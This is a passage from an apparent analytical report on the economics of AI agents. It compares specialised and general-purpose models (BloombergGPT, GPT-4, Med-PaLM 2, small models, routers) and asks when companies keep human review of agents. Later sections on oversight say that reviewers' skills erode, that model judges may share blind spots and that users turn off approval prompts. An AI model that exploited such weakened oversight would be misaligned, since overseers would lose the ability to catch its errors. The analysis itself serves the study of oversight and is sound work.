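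### What restraint would have to be worth

Tool World might have advantages that the model leaves out, such as greater safety or a fairer distribution of income. Sytsma calculates that these would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual GDP for a government to prefer Tool World. This is a single sum for the whole period to 2045 rather than a yearly amount.

To get this figure, Sytsma adds up each run's output over the 20 years, discounted at 8% a year, then finds the guaranteed amount a government would accept in place of the gamble over all 1,000 runs. A cautious government accepts less, because it gives less weight to the few runs with enormous growth. For the most cautious government Sytsma considers, restraint would have to be worth 1.2 times annual GDP, equivalent to raising Tool World's output by 10% throughout. For the least cautious, it would have to be worth 2.8 times annual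 GDP, or 23% more output.

These sums may look small beside an economy 3.55 times as large because most of Agent World's advantage comes late. At an 8% discount rate, a dollar of output in 2045 counts as 21 cents, and the estimate excludes output after that year. Sytsma estimates that if the difference in growth continued after 2045, the benefits of restraint would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times annual GDP.

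For the least cautious government, Sytsma's formula implies that Tool World is the better choice if it avoids a roughly one in ten chance that agents destroy the whole economy at the outset. This counts only lost output, not lives. If a government also places a high value on lives, avoiding a much smaller chance would be enough to justify Tool World.

Weak links could lower the threshold further. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the dangers. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to total output, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system. In that case, a country would lose less by waiting than Sytsma's figures imply and might avoid more harm.

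Sytsma also estimates that if agents became able to replicate themselves a year earlier, the economy would gain about 60% of annual GDP in the median run. But the calculation moves all of the economy's later growth forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without agents. By the same method, an economy growing steadily at 2% with no agents would appear to gain about 20% of GDP. A year's delay for safety testing would therefore probably cost less than 60% of annual GDP.

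### A nation's gain and a firm's motive

A government might compare these national totals, but a company considering agents looks at its own profits. Suppose a courier firm charges $100 for a batch of deliveries that costs it $95, leaving a profit of $5. Agents could cut its costs by $3. If it adopts them first, its profit rises to $8, an increase of 60%. When its rivals follow, competition pushes the price down to $97. Firms using agents then make $5 again, and customers keep the saving. A firm that still relied on people would make only $2.

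The country saves just 3% of the original price, yet each firm has a strong reason to switch. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly argues that firms cannot give up even marginal efficiencies once their competitors have adopted them, however modest AI's overall effect. The pressure that Gwern describes could therefore be intense even if agents added little to economic growth. For the same reason, Sytsma's estimate of a large national gain is not evidence that individual firms will feel this pressure.

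A firm may profit from automation that brings the country no gain. Karger and colleagues cite research by Abbott and Bogenschneider showing that existing tax systems let companies deduct the cost of automation while taxing labour. A company can then save money by replacing a worker with an agent that is no better and no cheaper before tax. It may also ignore any harm the agent's mistakes cause to people outside the company.

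With research, by contrast, the economy can gain more than the company that pays for it. In Sytsma's model, new technology raises productivity throughout the economy, but in practice competitors may copy what a company's AI researchers discover. Companies might therefore adopt agents quickly in customer service, where they keep more of the savings, and invest too little in research that would benefit everyone.

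Governments also face competitive pressure. Sytsma notes that if one country allowed agents and another did not, the first could grow far faster and global power could shift. The model has no second country, trade or war, so it cannot show whether the slower country would catch up by importing the technology. But a government that would prefer every country to keep to tools might still allow agents for fear of falling behind.

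### Who would own the agents

Sytsma's equations imply how income would be divided if everyone earned what their labour or property added to output. In the earlier example, where agents outnumber people nine to one and are equally productive, the owners of physical capital would receive 35% of national income and the owners of the agents 58.5%. Human workers would receive 6.5%, compared with 65% in Tool World. They would not necessarily be poorer, because total income would be much larger and further investment in machines and buildings would raise wages. But most people would depend far more on owning assets, or on a government willing to tax asset owners.

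The model doesn't specify who would own the agents. Millions of households could own them through their pension funds, or three AI companies could own them all and rent them out. GDP would be the same in either case, but in the second the three companies could threaten to withdraw most of a country's workforce. Sytsma warns that concentrated ownership could worsen inequality even as output grows.

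Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the richest 10% of American households to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 in the scenario where AI advances rapidly. The share was last that high in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. But the richest 10% would still be millions of households, so this forecast does not measure how much power a few AI companies would have. One relevant measure is the share of AI's value that goes to the companies that develop it, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds little direct evidence on this.

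## BloombergGPT and small models: when a specialised model pays

Sytsma's model can't help a company choose between a narrow AI model and a general-purpose one. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, made that choice for its own products and published a detailed account of the result.

### A language model for finance

Bloomberg's software has to handle many kinds of text, which favours a general-purpose model, but most of its uses are in finance. Researchers in science and medicine had already found that fairly small models trained only on their field's writing could beat larger general ones. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's compromise, which was to train one model on financial and general text in roughly equal parts. The model has 50.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The financial text came to 363 billion tokens (words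 or parts of words), and public collections of web pages, books, computer code and encyclopedia articles supplied another 345 billion.

BloombergGPT was specialised but not strictly narrow. Its training took 2.36 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, enough for it to count as general-purpose under the European Commission's later rule of thumb.

Bloomberg had too little financial text for its computing budget. Formulas for matching a model's size to its training data suggested using about 1.1 trillion tokens with that budget, but Bloomberg had about 700 billion. It could have added more general text, but its researchers wanted finance to remain at least half of the total. A model for a smaller field would reach this limit sooner. Bloomberg also did not have exclusive access to all of the financial text. More than four-fifths of it came from websites the company had selected as relevant to finance,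 and less than 2% was its own news and analysis.

Training BloombergGPT took about 53 days on 512 processors, or roughly 650,000 processor-hours. *FinGPT* (2023), which proposes a more open alternative, puts the cost at $2.67 million, or about $4 per processor-hour. That estimate covers only the successful run, whereas Bloomberg had budgeted for 1.3 million hours, with about 30% in reserve for failures and restarts. Neither the estimate nor the budget includes salaries or the cost of the documents the company had spent forty years collecting.

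The compromise worked in the comparisons Bloomberg could make. BloombergGPT clearly beat three general-purpose models on financial tasks, including BLOOM, which has more than three times as many parameters, and it did about as well or better on general tasks. But the paper came out in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4, so the comparisons did not include that model.

### GPT-4 on the same tests

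Bloomberg did not release its model, so outsiders could compare GPT-4 only with the scores in Bloomberg's paper. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, made this comparison on five public tests and included small models that other researchers had trained for one task each. Scores are out of 100. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers, and the other rows give a score that is lowered both by missing right answers and by giving wrong ones.

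| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the attitude of news and posts to a particular subject | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodity prices | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about figures in company reports | 76 | 43 | 61 |

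GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests. The gap was widest for judging financial news, at 35 points, and almost as wide for answering questions about company reports, which requires several steps of reasoning and arithmetic. BloombergGPT won only at finding names. That test had just 98 samples, and GPT-NeoX, a general-purpose model less than half the size of BloombergGPT, did equally well on it, so the win is poor evidence that training on financial text helped.

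The small models did much better. They easily beat GPT-4 at sorting headlines and finding names, and nearly matched it at judging attitudes. A small model also scored 56 to GPT-4's 47 at identifying how people and companies in a filing are related. These models are narrow in the strict sense, since a headline sorter can do nothing else. BloombergGPT had cost millions of dollars to train, yet it reasoned less well than GPT-4 and lacked the intensive single-task training that made the small models so accurate.

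The training examples have to closely resemble the real work. The name-finding model scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements, but the same kind of model scored only 17 after training on general text. A buyer without suitable examples might get much worse results from a narrow model than from GPT-4.

The comparison was not ideal for Bloomberg either. GPT-4's training data might have included some of these public test questions. Bloomberg had also built 12 internal tests that were closer to its business, and outsiders could not run GPT-4 on those. BloombergGPT may have been better at Bloomberg's own work than these results suggest.

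### The same contest in medicine

Google made its specialised model, Med-PaLM 2, differently, by fine-tuning a general-purpose model on medical questions. Specialised training seemed worthwhile at that point, because Med-PaLM 2 correctly answered 86.5% of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, while GPT-4 got 81.4% right when its prompt included five fixed examples.

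In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model. They first had GPT-4 explain its answers to practice questions, and threw away every explanation that led to a wrong answer. For each exam question, their software looked up the five most similar practice questions and showed them to GPT-4 with the explanations. GPT-4 answered the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software took the most common answer. With this method, GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the nine medical tests, though on one of them by only 0.2 points, and tied on the other.

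The method also reduced the need for medical experts. GPT-4 scored 86.9% when it learned from explanations it had written itself, and 83.8% when it learned from those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. But the method still needed practice questions with known answers, and asking each question five times multiplies the running cost. Med-PaLM 2 was no cheaper to run, because its procedure could call the model 44 times for one question.

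Nori and colleagues all worked for Microsoft or OpenAI, which had an interest in the result. They warn that exam scores do not show how a system would perform in a clinic. Buyers may care more that the same method raised GPT-4's scores by about as much in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing as in medicine. A law firm with no use for Med-PaLM 2 could have reused the method at little cost.

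Developers have replaced all of these models since 2023, so the scores do not measure today's gap. They still show how an improvement in a general-purpose model can benefit finance and medicine at the same time, without either industry paying to train the model.

### How many tasks repay the training

Suppose a specialised model and a general-purpose one do a task equally well. The specialised model costs F to build and c_s each time it does the task. The general-purpose model costs the buyer nothing to build and c_g per task. After n tasks, the buyer has spent F + c_s n on the specialised model, or c_g n on the general one. The specialised model is cheaper once

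n > F / (c_g − c_s)

Suppose, for illustration, that a specialised model costs $2 million to build (F) and 0.2 cents per task to run (c_s), while a general-purpose model costs 2 cents per task (c_g). The specialised model saves 1.8 cents per task, so it pays for itself after about 111 million tasks. If a better general-purpose model will make it obsolete in six months, the company needs to run about 18.5 million tasks a month to break even.

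| Change to the example | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| No change | 111 million |
| Price of the general-purpose model halves | 250 million |
| Running cost of the specialised model halves | 105 million |
| Specialised model makes one extra mistake per 200 tasks, at $2 a mistake | 250 million |
| Fixed cost falls to $20,000 | 1.1 million |

If the supplier of the general-purpose model cuts its price, an equal percentage cut in the specialised model's running cost would make up for little of the lost savings, because that model is already so cheap to run. If the general-purpose model's price fell to 0.2 cents, the specialised model would never pay for itself.

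The row for mistakes shows what happens if the two models differ in quality. If each mistake costs $2, one extra mistake by the specialised model in 200 tasks adds an average of 1 cent per task, which is more than half of the saving. One extra mistake in 100 would eliminate the saving. But the specialised model can also make fewer mistakes, as with the financial headlines. If it made one fewer per 200 tasks, it would break even after only 71 million tasks.

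Real differences in running cost can be larger than in this example. *LLMRank* (2025) lists what several older models cost to run on the same tests. A set of school mathematics problems cost $63.68 with GPT-4 and $0.69 with Mistral-7B, a small open model. The two are not equally good at mathematics, so only part of the difference would be a saving.

Buyers can also pay more per task while the price per token falls. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied the records of OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to more than 300 models. The average request grew about fourfold, to more than 6,000 tokens, largely because programmers were sending whole files of code. If the price per token halves but a task needs four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Falling token prices therefore do not always weaken the case for specialised models.

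A better general-purpose model may not make a specialised one obsolete. When a small model already sorts 95% of headlines correctly, a more capable model has little room to improve on it. The specialised model is more likely to become obsolete if its task keeps changing. *FinGPT* warns that a model of financial markets soon becomes outdated and needs expensive retraining, and the financial documents used to train BloombergGPT end in July 2022.

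### Small models made from large ones

Few companies have to spend as much as Bloomberg did, because they can start from a model that someone else has trained. Belcak and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that agents should use small models for most of their work. They call a model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

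An agent built for one purpose uses only a fraction of a large model's abilities. A travel agent's software might ask a model to pull the dates out of a booking email thousands of times a day, a task that requires no knowledge of chemistry. The surrounding software also needs the dates in one exact format. A small model trained to use only that format could make fewer formatting errors than a large model trained on many.

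Belcak and colleagues propose that a company gradually move its agent's recurring tasks from a large model to small ones. The company first records the agent's requests to the large model and the responses. After removing private information, it groups the requests by task and fine-tunes a small model for each. They consider 10,000 to 100,000 examples enough for fine-tuning. The company can also train a small model to imitate the large model's answers, a technique called distillation. It keeps the large model for unusual requests and retrains the small ones as its work changes.

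Fine-tuning a small model has a far lower fixed cost. Belcak and colleagues say it takes only a few processor-hours, which would cost less than $100 at the rate implied for BloombergGPT. Most of the expense would be staff time. If the whole project cost $20,000, the model in the earlier example would pay for itself after 1.1 million tasks, which a busy company might reach in weeks.

They also estimate that a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters needs 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computing to serve as one with 7 billion. The difference in price can be smaller, because a large supplier can keep its machines busy by combining requests from thousands of customers, while a company with its own model may leave its machine idle for much of the day. Suppose a server costs $2 an hour and can handle 1,000 tasks in that time, or 0.2 cents each. If only 100 tasks arrive, each costs 2 cents,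 the same as with the general-purpose model in the example. Belcak and colleagues accept this objection as valid and say that "the jury is still out", although they expect better software for sharing machines to weaken it.

Others object that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however simple the task. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, and that well-designed agents break hard problems into easy steps. The small models that beat GPT-4 on headlines and names support the first reply. The second is less certain, because something has to divide the problem correctly, and that step may need a large model. A small model may also save a company little if an agent's mistakes are expensive or if model fees are small compared with salaries, which is why many teams choose the best model they can get.

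Some buyers need a small model even if it saves no money, such as the maker of a drone that must steer itself using a cheap chip. For everyone else, the case for small models depends heavily on large ones. Med-PaLM 2 was a fine-tuned general-purpose model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made a family of small reasoning models by training them on the output of its large one. Once a company has a small model on its own machines, the large model's developer cannot easily take it away, but the company still needs a large model when it wants a better small one.

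### Sending each task to a suitable model

A company can use more than one model, with a router, a program that sends each request to the model most likely to handle it well at a reasonable price. With the prices in the earlier example, a company that sent 80% of its tasks to the small model and 20% to the large one would pay an average of 0.56 cents per task instead of 2 cents. It could also try the small model on every task and send the large model only the tasks whose answers failed a check. If a fifth failed, the average would be 0.6 cents.

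The saving of about 70% excludes the cost of the router or the check, and it holds only if neither makes mistakes. If the router sent one task in 100 to the wrong model, and each error cost $2 to fix, the average cost per task would rise by 2 cents and the company would have been better off using the large model for everything. Routing is therefore best suited to work where mistakes are cheap to fix or easy to detect, such as code that can be checked with a reliable test.

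Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, propose routing requests among thousands of models from different developers. Independent "judge" models would rate the others on qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias, and routers would use these ratings and the customer's preferences to choose a model. Many of the authors work for Martian, a company that develops routers, and the paper argues for the idea without measuring how well it works.

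They compare a general-purpose model with a family doctor who attempts brain surgery, and cite the economist David Ricardo's finding that specialising raises total output even if one party is better at everything. But Ricardo's argument depends on each party having limited time. A surgeon who treats colds has less time to operate, whereas a supplier with enough hardware can run another copy of its general-purpose model. Much of the reason humans specialise therefore doesn't apply to models, which leaves cost as the main case for small ones.

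The paper also cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as more voters join, provided each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Language models are often trained on similar text, and some are trained on each other's answers, so several models acting as judges might easily make the same mistake.

### What customers used in 2025

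OpenRouter's customers can switch easily between models, and its records show that open (downloadable) models handled about a third of their tokens by late 2025. Closed models handled about 70% over the full year. Chinese open models grew fastest, from as little as 1.2% of tokens in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

This does not mean that a third of the market went to specialised models, because many of the leading open models are general-purpose. More than half of open models' tokens went on role-play and interactive stories, partly because these models have fewer content restrictions. Among open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to medium and large ones, the opposite of what Belcak and colleagues hoped for. But Aubakirova and colleagues point out that companies often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter cannot count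 their use, so total use of small models may have grown.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because a company content with one supplier has little need for a platform offering hundreds of models. The records therefore probably overstate open models' share of business use. Tully and colleagues estimate that three closed suppliers had 88% of companies' use through programming interfaces. Token counts also understate the closed suppliers' share of revenue if their models cost more per token. Several of the study's authors work for OpenRouter, which benefits when customers use many suppliers.

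Downloads follow a similar pattern. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the website Hugging Face offers more than 200,000 models that generate text, and that five of the ten most downloaded in July 2025 were general-purpose models less than a year old. People still gathered around a few recent general models despite the many alternatives, although download counts don't measure how much people used them.

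Specialised models did succeed in programming, where the number of tasks is enormous. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Qwen2.5 Coder, an open programming model, created most of the early demand for medium-sized open models. By late 2025, Grok Code Fast 1, a closed programming model from xAI, was the most used of the models designed to reason step by step. The break-even formula predicts this, because a large fixed cost matters little when a supplier can spread it over so much work. But xAI also sells general-purpose models, so the success of its programming model did not bring a new, specialised supplier into the market.

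Evidence on savings is much weaker than evidence on use. No independent study seems to have measured how much companies saved in 2025 or 2026 by replacing large models with small ones, and many of the available figures come from businesses that sell routers or small models. The calculations above show how companies could save money, but not how often they do.

### An auction between specialists and a generalist

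*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which specialists and a generalist competed directly. The researchers built an artificial economy of agents that bid for the right to work on a problem. At each step, the highest bidder takes an action and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent can therefore earn money by finishing the problem or by leaving it in a state that others will pay to take over. Agents also pay rent. The system deletes those that go bankrupt and makes altered copies of the richest.

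One set of problems consisted of questions about companies' financial filings. Each specialist could use only one of four tools, such as a search of the filings. The researchers then added a generalist that could use all four. The number of generalists rose briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to one, while the most successful kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues explain that the specialists developed precise rules for their own part of the work, while the generalist's instructions became long and vague.

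The specialists also worked well together. Groups of them answered 52.5% of the financial questions correctly on average, compared with 45% for a single agent with every tool. The evidence from mathematics is weaker. The paper highlights a group that scored 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent, but that was the group's best run, and its average was only 43.9%.

The auction also gives newcomers an advantage that real markets do not. The system sets each new agent's bid just above its competitors' bids, so it is certain to win the first auction it enters. A real company with a promising specialised product may never persuade a customer to try it. *Beyond Monoliths* attributes this partly to all-in-one chat products, which give users little reason to look for a specialist.

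Every agent, including the generalist, used the same unchanged language model with written instructions, so the experiment tested narrow deployment rather than narrow models. It suggests that dividing work between restricted agents can improve results even when they all use one general-purpose model. In a real market, that model's supplier would collect a fee each time an agent acted, regardless of which agents went bankrupt.

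### Does specialisation spread the market?

The economies of scope behind general-purpose models depend on a comparison of costs. If C(x, y) is the cost to one producer of making amounts x and y of two products, they exist when

C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y)

Suppose a general-purpose model costs $500 million to train and can replace specialised models that cost $2 million each. If running costs are equal, the general model is cheaper for 1,000 fields, where separate models would cost $2 billion, but not for 100, where they would cost $200 million. Once the general model exists, its supplier can enter another field at very little extra cost, while a newcomer must recover its whole investment from that field alone.

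This explains why one model might serve many industries, but not why only a few companies should sell such models. Training must also cost so much, relative to the size of the market, that there is room for only a few suppliers. Quirke and colleagues argue that it does, and add that good training data and skilled researchers are scarce. They worry that companies will rush their safety work if they expect the winner to take nearly everything.

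If specialised models pay only for companies with large private archives and millions of similar tasks, each industry might end up with one dominant supplier rather than several competing ones. A better BloombergGPT could have made banks more dependent on Bloomberg, even while it reduced Bloomberg's own dependence on OpenAI.

Cheap open models are more likely to spread supply across many developers. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-model use on OpenRouter. A year later, no single open model had more than about a quarter, and new ones could gain substantial use within weeks. But supply was still concentrated among a few developers. Over the whole period, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta produced about 70% of the tokens from the ten largest open-model developers.

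But market share gives the developer of an open model less immediate control over its customers. Customers who have downloaded DeepSeek's model can keep running it even if the company raises its prices, closes or disapproves of what they do. A closed supplier with the same share could withdraw its model from all its customers. Developers of open models can still influence customers more slowly by no longer releasing new versions, in which case the existing models and any distilled from them would become outdated.

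Routing helps smaller suppliers only if it is fair to them. A company that controlled the most popular router could favour its own models or charge others for traffic, much as a dominant search engine can with websites. That company might then decide which models get used, even if thousands were for sale. Customers could guard against this by testing the router's choices or by keeping the ability to choose a model directly.

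Even a market divided among many suppliers could remove a restraint on governments. If a police force can track demonstrators with a downloaded model on its own computers, no supplier can stop it by refusing service.

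## Commercial agents: general-purpose models in restricted workflows

A company that wants a predictable AI agent can buy a general-purpose model and restrict what it does, rather than train a specialised one. Pan and colleagues found that this was the usual arrangement among the business agents they examined in 2025, including one that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. People normally checked the results, so the future of this arrangement depends largely on how long companies will keep paying for those checks.

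### Twenty interviews and 86 deployed systems

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each about how their agents worked. They also ran an online survey of people who build agents. It drew 306 valid responses, and they based their main results on the 86 that described systems already in use or on trial with real users.

Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, and ten of them named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's models. Fourteen teams used models without further training. Five fine-tuned a model for at least some of their customers, and one, working on scientific discovery, used models trained by trial and reward. Sixteen teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, in an isolated sandbox where mistakes could do no damage, and that team ran automatic tests before any change took effect.

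In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question, so 68% is about 41 systems. The step count is a rough measure of how much freedom a system has, because a step might be a trivial lookup or an important decision. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research projects, agents ran for longer. They infer that teams tighten the limits before release. But they did not follow individual systems over time, so the difference may instead arise because loosely restricted systems seldom reached customers.

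The sample is not representative. The researchers started with teams they knew at large technology companies and advertised the survey through their professional networks and at events for people who build agents. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Developers described their own systems, and nobody audited them. The researchers learned little about agents that companies had abandoned. If companies restricted their failed agents as tightly, the restrictions can't explain why the others succeeded. Pan and colleagues offer the results as evidence of how developers make these choices rather than as estimates of how common each practice is.

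### From a patient's record to an insurance request

Some insurers pay for a treatment only if they approve it beforehand, so clinicians have to gather evidence that the patient needs it. If a surgeon wants approval for a knee operation, for example, the agent first looks up what the patient's policy covers. It then reviews whether the operation is medically necessary, perhaps by searching the patient's medical record for the months of physiotherapy that the insurer expects. Finally, it identifies risks, such as a missing scan that might lead to a refusal.

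Experts then check the responses with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest. The random sample helps them find some of the wrong responses with high scores, which they would otherwise miss.

A team like this loses little by waiting for a reviewer. Developers told Pan and colleagues that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as a staff member, who has to fit the task around other work. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. The pressure Gwern described, to remove a person who slows the agent down, is therefore weaker in paperwork than in trading. It is stronger for the five interviewed teams that needed immediate responses. Two of these had built voice agents, and waiting for a person to approve each sentence would ruin a phone call.

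### Why developers accept the restrictions

Developers' main concern is reliability. When 29 survey respondents ranked the difficulties of building agents, 11 put core technical performance, which includes consistent and correct behaviour, first. Only one put transparency and governance first.

Mistakes are also hard to detect automatically. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code, but the insurance team had no equivalent test and, without public data, spent months collecting and labelling examples. Of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on human checks and about half used a language model as a judge. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the results.

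Developers restrict what an agent can do as well as how long it can run. Six interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, so the agents can view a company's systems but not change them. One of these agents investigates software failures and proposes a plan, which an engineer must carry out. It is closer to tool AI, although its builders call it an agent.

The person who checks the output is usually the largest expense, because model fees are small beside an expert's wages. Researchers disagree about whether these checks will last. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes them to models that are not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. If so, better models could make the checks unnecessary. Pan and colleagues think humans could remain involved by design. Whether the checks last depends partly on how much they save compared with what they cost.

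### When a check pays for itself

If an agent makes a mistake in a fraction p of cases, each mistake costs the company L, and reviewers catch a fraction d of the mistakes, then checking a case saves the company p × L × d on average. If a check costs k, the company should keep it as long as

p × L × d > k

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, each mistake costs $500, and reviewers catch 80% of mistakes. Checking a case then saves $8 on average. If a check costs $5, or six minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour, the company gains by keeping it. If a better model is wrong in only 1% of cases, a check saves $4 on average and the company gains by dropping it. The break-even error rate is 1.25%.

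| Change to the example, with checks at $5 each | A check saves | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $8 | Keep |
| Error rate falls to 1% | $4 | Drop |
| Error rate falls to 1%, but each mistake costs $1,000 | $8 | Keep |
| Reviewers catch only 40% of mistakes | $4 | Drop |

Better models therefore weaken the case for checking any particular task. But companies may also give them more important tasks, where mistakes cost more. A hospital might stop checking the agent's work on requests for routine scans and start using it, with checks, on requests for expensive operations.

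A company may also drop its checks because its reviewers have got worse, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it. Reviews also suffer when approval requests are too frequent or rushed, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people become expert reviewers by doing junior work, so companies that automate that work may eventually run short of reviewers.

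A company may not know how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Researchers can't yet offer much help, because most experiments on this use artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says research on how people oversee AI in their actual work is only beginning.

The company could have a second model do the checking instead. Even a poor one might pay for itself. At an error rate of 1%, a model that caught a fifth of the mistakes would save $1 a case, and it might cost only 10 cents to run. But managers who see that every case has passed a check may decide they no longer need the human reviewers. Similar models can also have the same blind spots, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns, so the second model may miss the mistakes that the first one makes.

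A company can also check only some cases. If 10,000 cases contain 100 mistakes, a confidence score might flag 2,000 doubtful cases that contain 60 of them. The error rate among the flagged cases is 3%, so checking one saves $12. Among the rest it is 0.5%, so a check saves only $2. The company should check the flagged cases, plus a small random sample of the others to confirm that the score still works.

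The benefit depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patients' records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and its confidence, and the researchers calculated what would happen if people reviewed every answer below a chosen confidence level.

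Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At $5 a check, GPT-5.4 would cost 48 cents more per case to supervise, a difference buyers would miss if they compared only accuracy. The method relies on assumptions about how often reviewers are right, and most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers. A hospital would probably want far more than 76% reliability, which would require more review.

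### When other people bear the loss

The company's calculation includes only its own losses. Suppose each mistake in an insurance request also costs a patient $1,500 through delayed treatment or unexpected bills. At an error rate of 1%, a $5 check prevents an average loss per case of $4 for the company and $12 for patients. The $16 total is well above the cost of the check, but the company still gains by dropping it. Over 10,000 cases, the company would save $50,000 on checks and lose $40,000 through extra mistakes, while patients would lose $120,000.

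When everyone's losses are counted, the check is worthwhile until the model's error rate falls to about 0.3%. The company counts only its own losses, so it stops checking at 1.25%, when the model still makes about four times as many mistakes. As the error rate falls from 1.25% to 0.3%, the company gains by not checking, and patients bear the losses from errors the check would have caught.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats this as the central market failure in an economy of AI agents, and recommends liability rules that make companies pay for the harm. A company that had to compensate patients in full would keep the check as long as it was worth having. But patients would first have to discover the mistake and show that the agent had caused it. A patient whose request fails because the agent overlooked a document may assume that the insurer would have refused anyway.

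### Are the limits loosening?

Much of the detailed evidence on how people supervised agents in early 2026 comes from a supplier, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its programming agent, and agents that customers built on its models. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled. The typical run hardly changed, at around 45 seconds.

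The increase was gradual and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. It concludes that the models could handle more autonomy than people allowed them.

People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. By default, users have to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newer users. Many seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching for trouble, although people who distrusted the agent may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions. Watching suits programming because people can test code before they release it, but it would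 suit insurance requests less well because a reviewer needs medical knowledge to notice mistakes.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that used its models, almost half of them in software engineering. A person seemed to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where an expert's judgement might be most useful. This is partly because nobody can easily approve every step of a long job.

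Anthropic therefore advises governments not to require human approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats such approval as impossible for long chains of actions. The paper recommends that humans make decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and allows for fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. A company following this advice would still have to watch for changes in the work, because a good record on routine requests is weak evidence of how an agent will handle unusual ones.

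Products on sale already allow much more autonomy than most of Pan and colleagues' teams permitted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 13 of them on platforms where businesses build their own. On several of these platforms, an employee designs the agent step by step, and the agent can then respond to an event such as a new email without human involvement. HubSpot's platform requires approval of actions by default, but customers can let automatically triggered agents run without it. The index excludes agents with little autonomy and those limited to one field, so it shows what businesses can buy rather than what they typically use.

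There is much less evidence on companies that later gave their agents more freedom or withdrew them, and no public count seems to show how many did either in 2026. Anthropic's staff intervened 3.3 times on average per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. The evidence on withdrawals is mainly a forecast. Pan and colleagues cite a June 2025 Reuters report in which the research company Gartner predicted that businesses would scrap over 40% of their agent projects by 2027. The limits have clearly loosened for some programmers, who can check results easily, but it is too early to assume the same of hospitals and banks.

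### Approvers and suppliers

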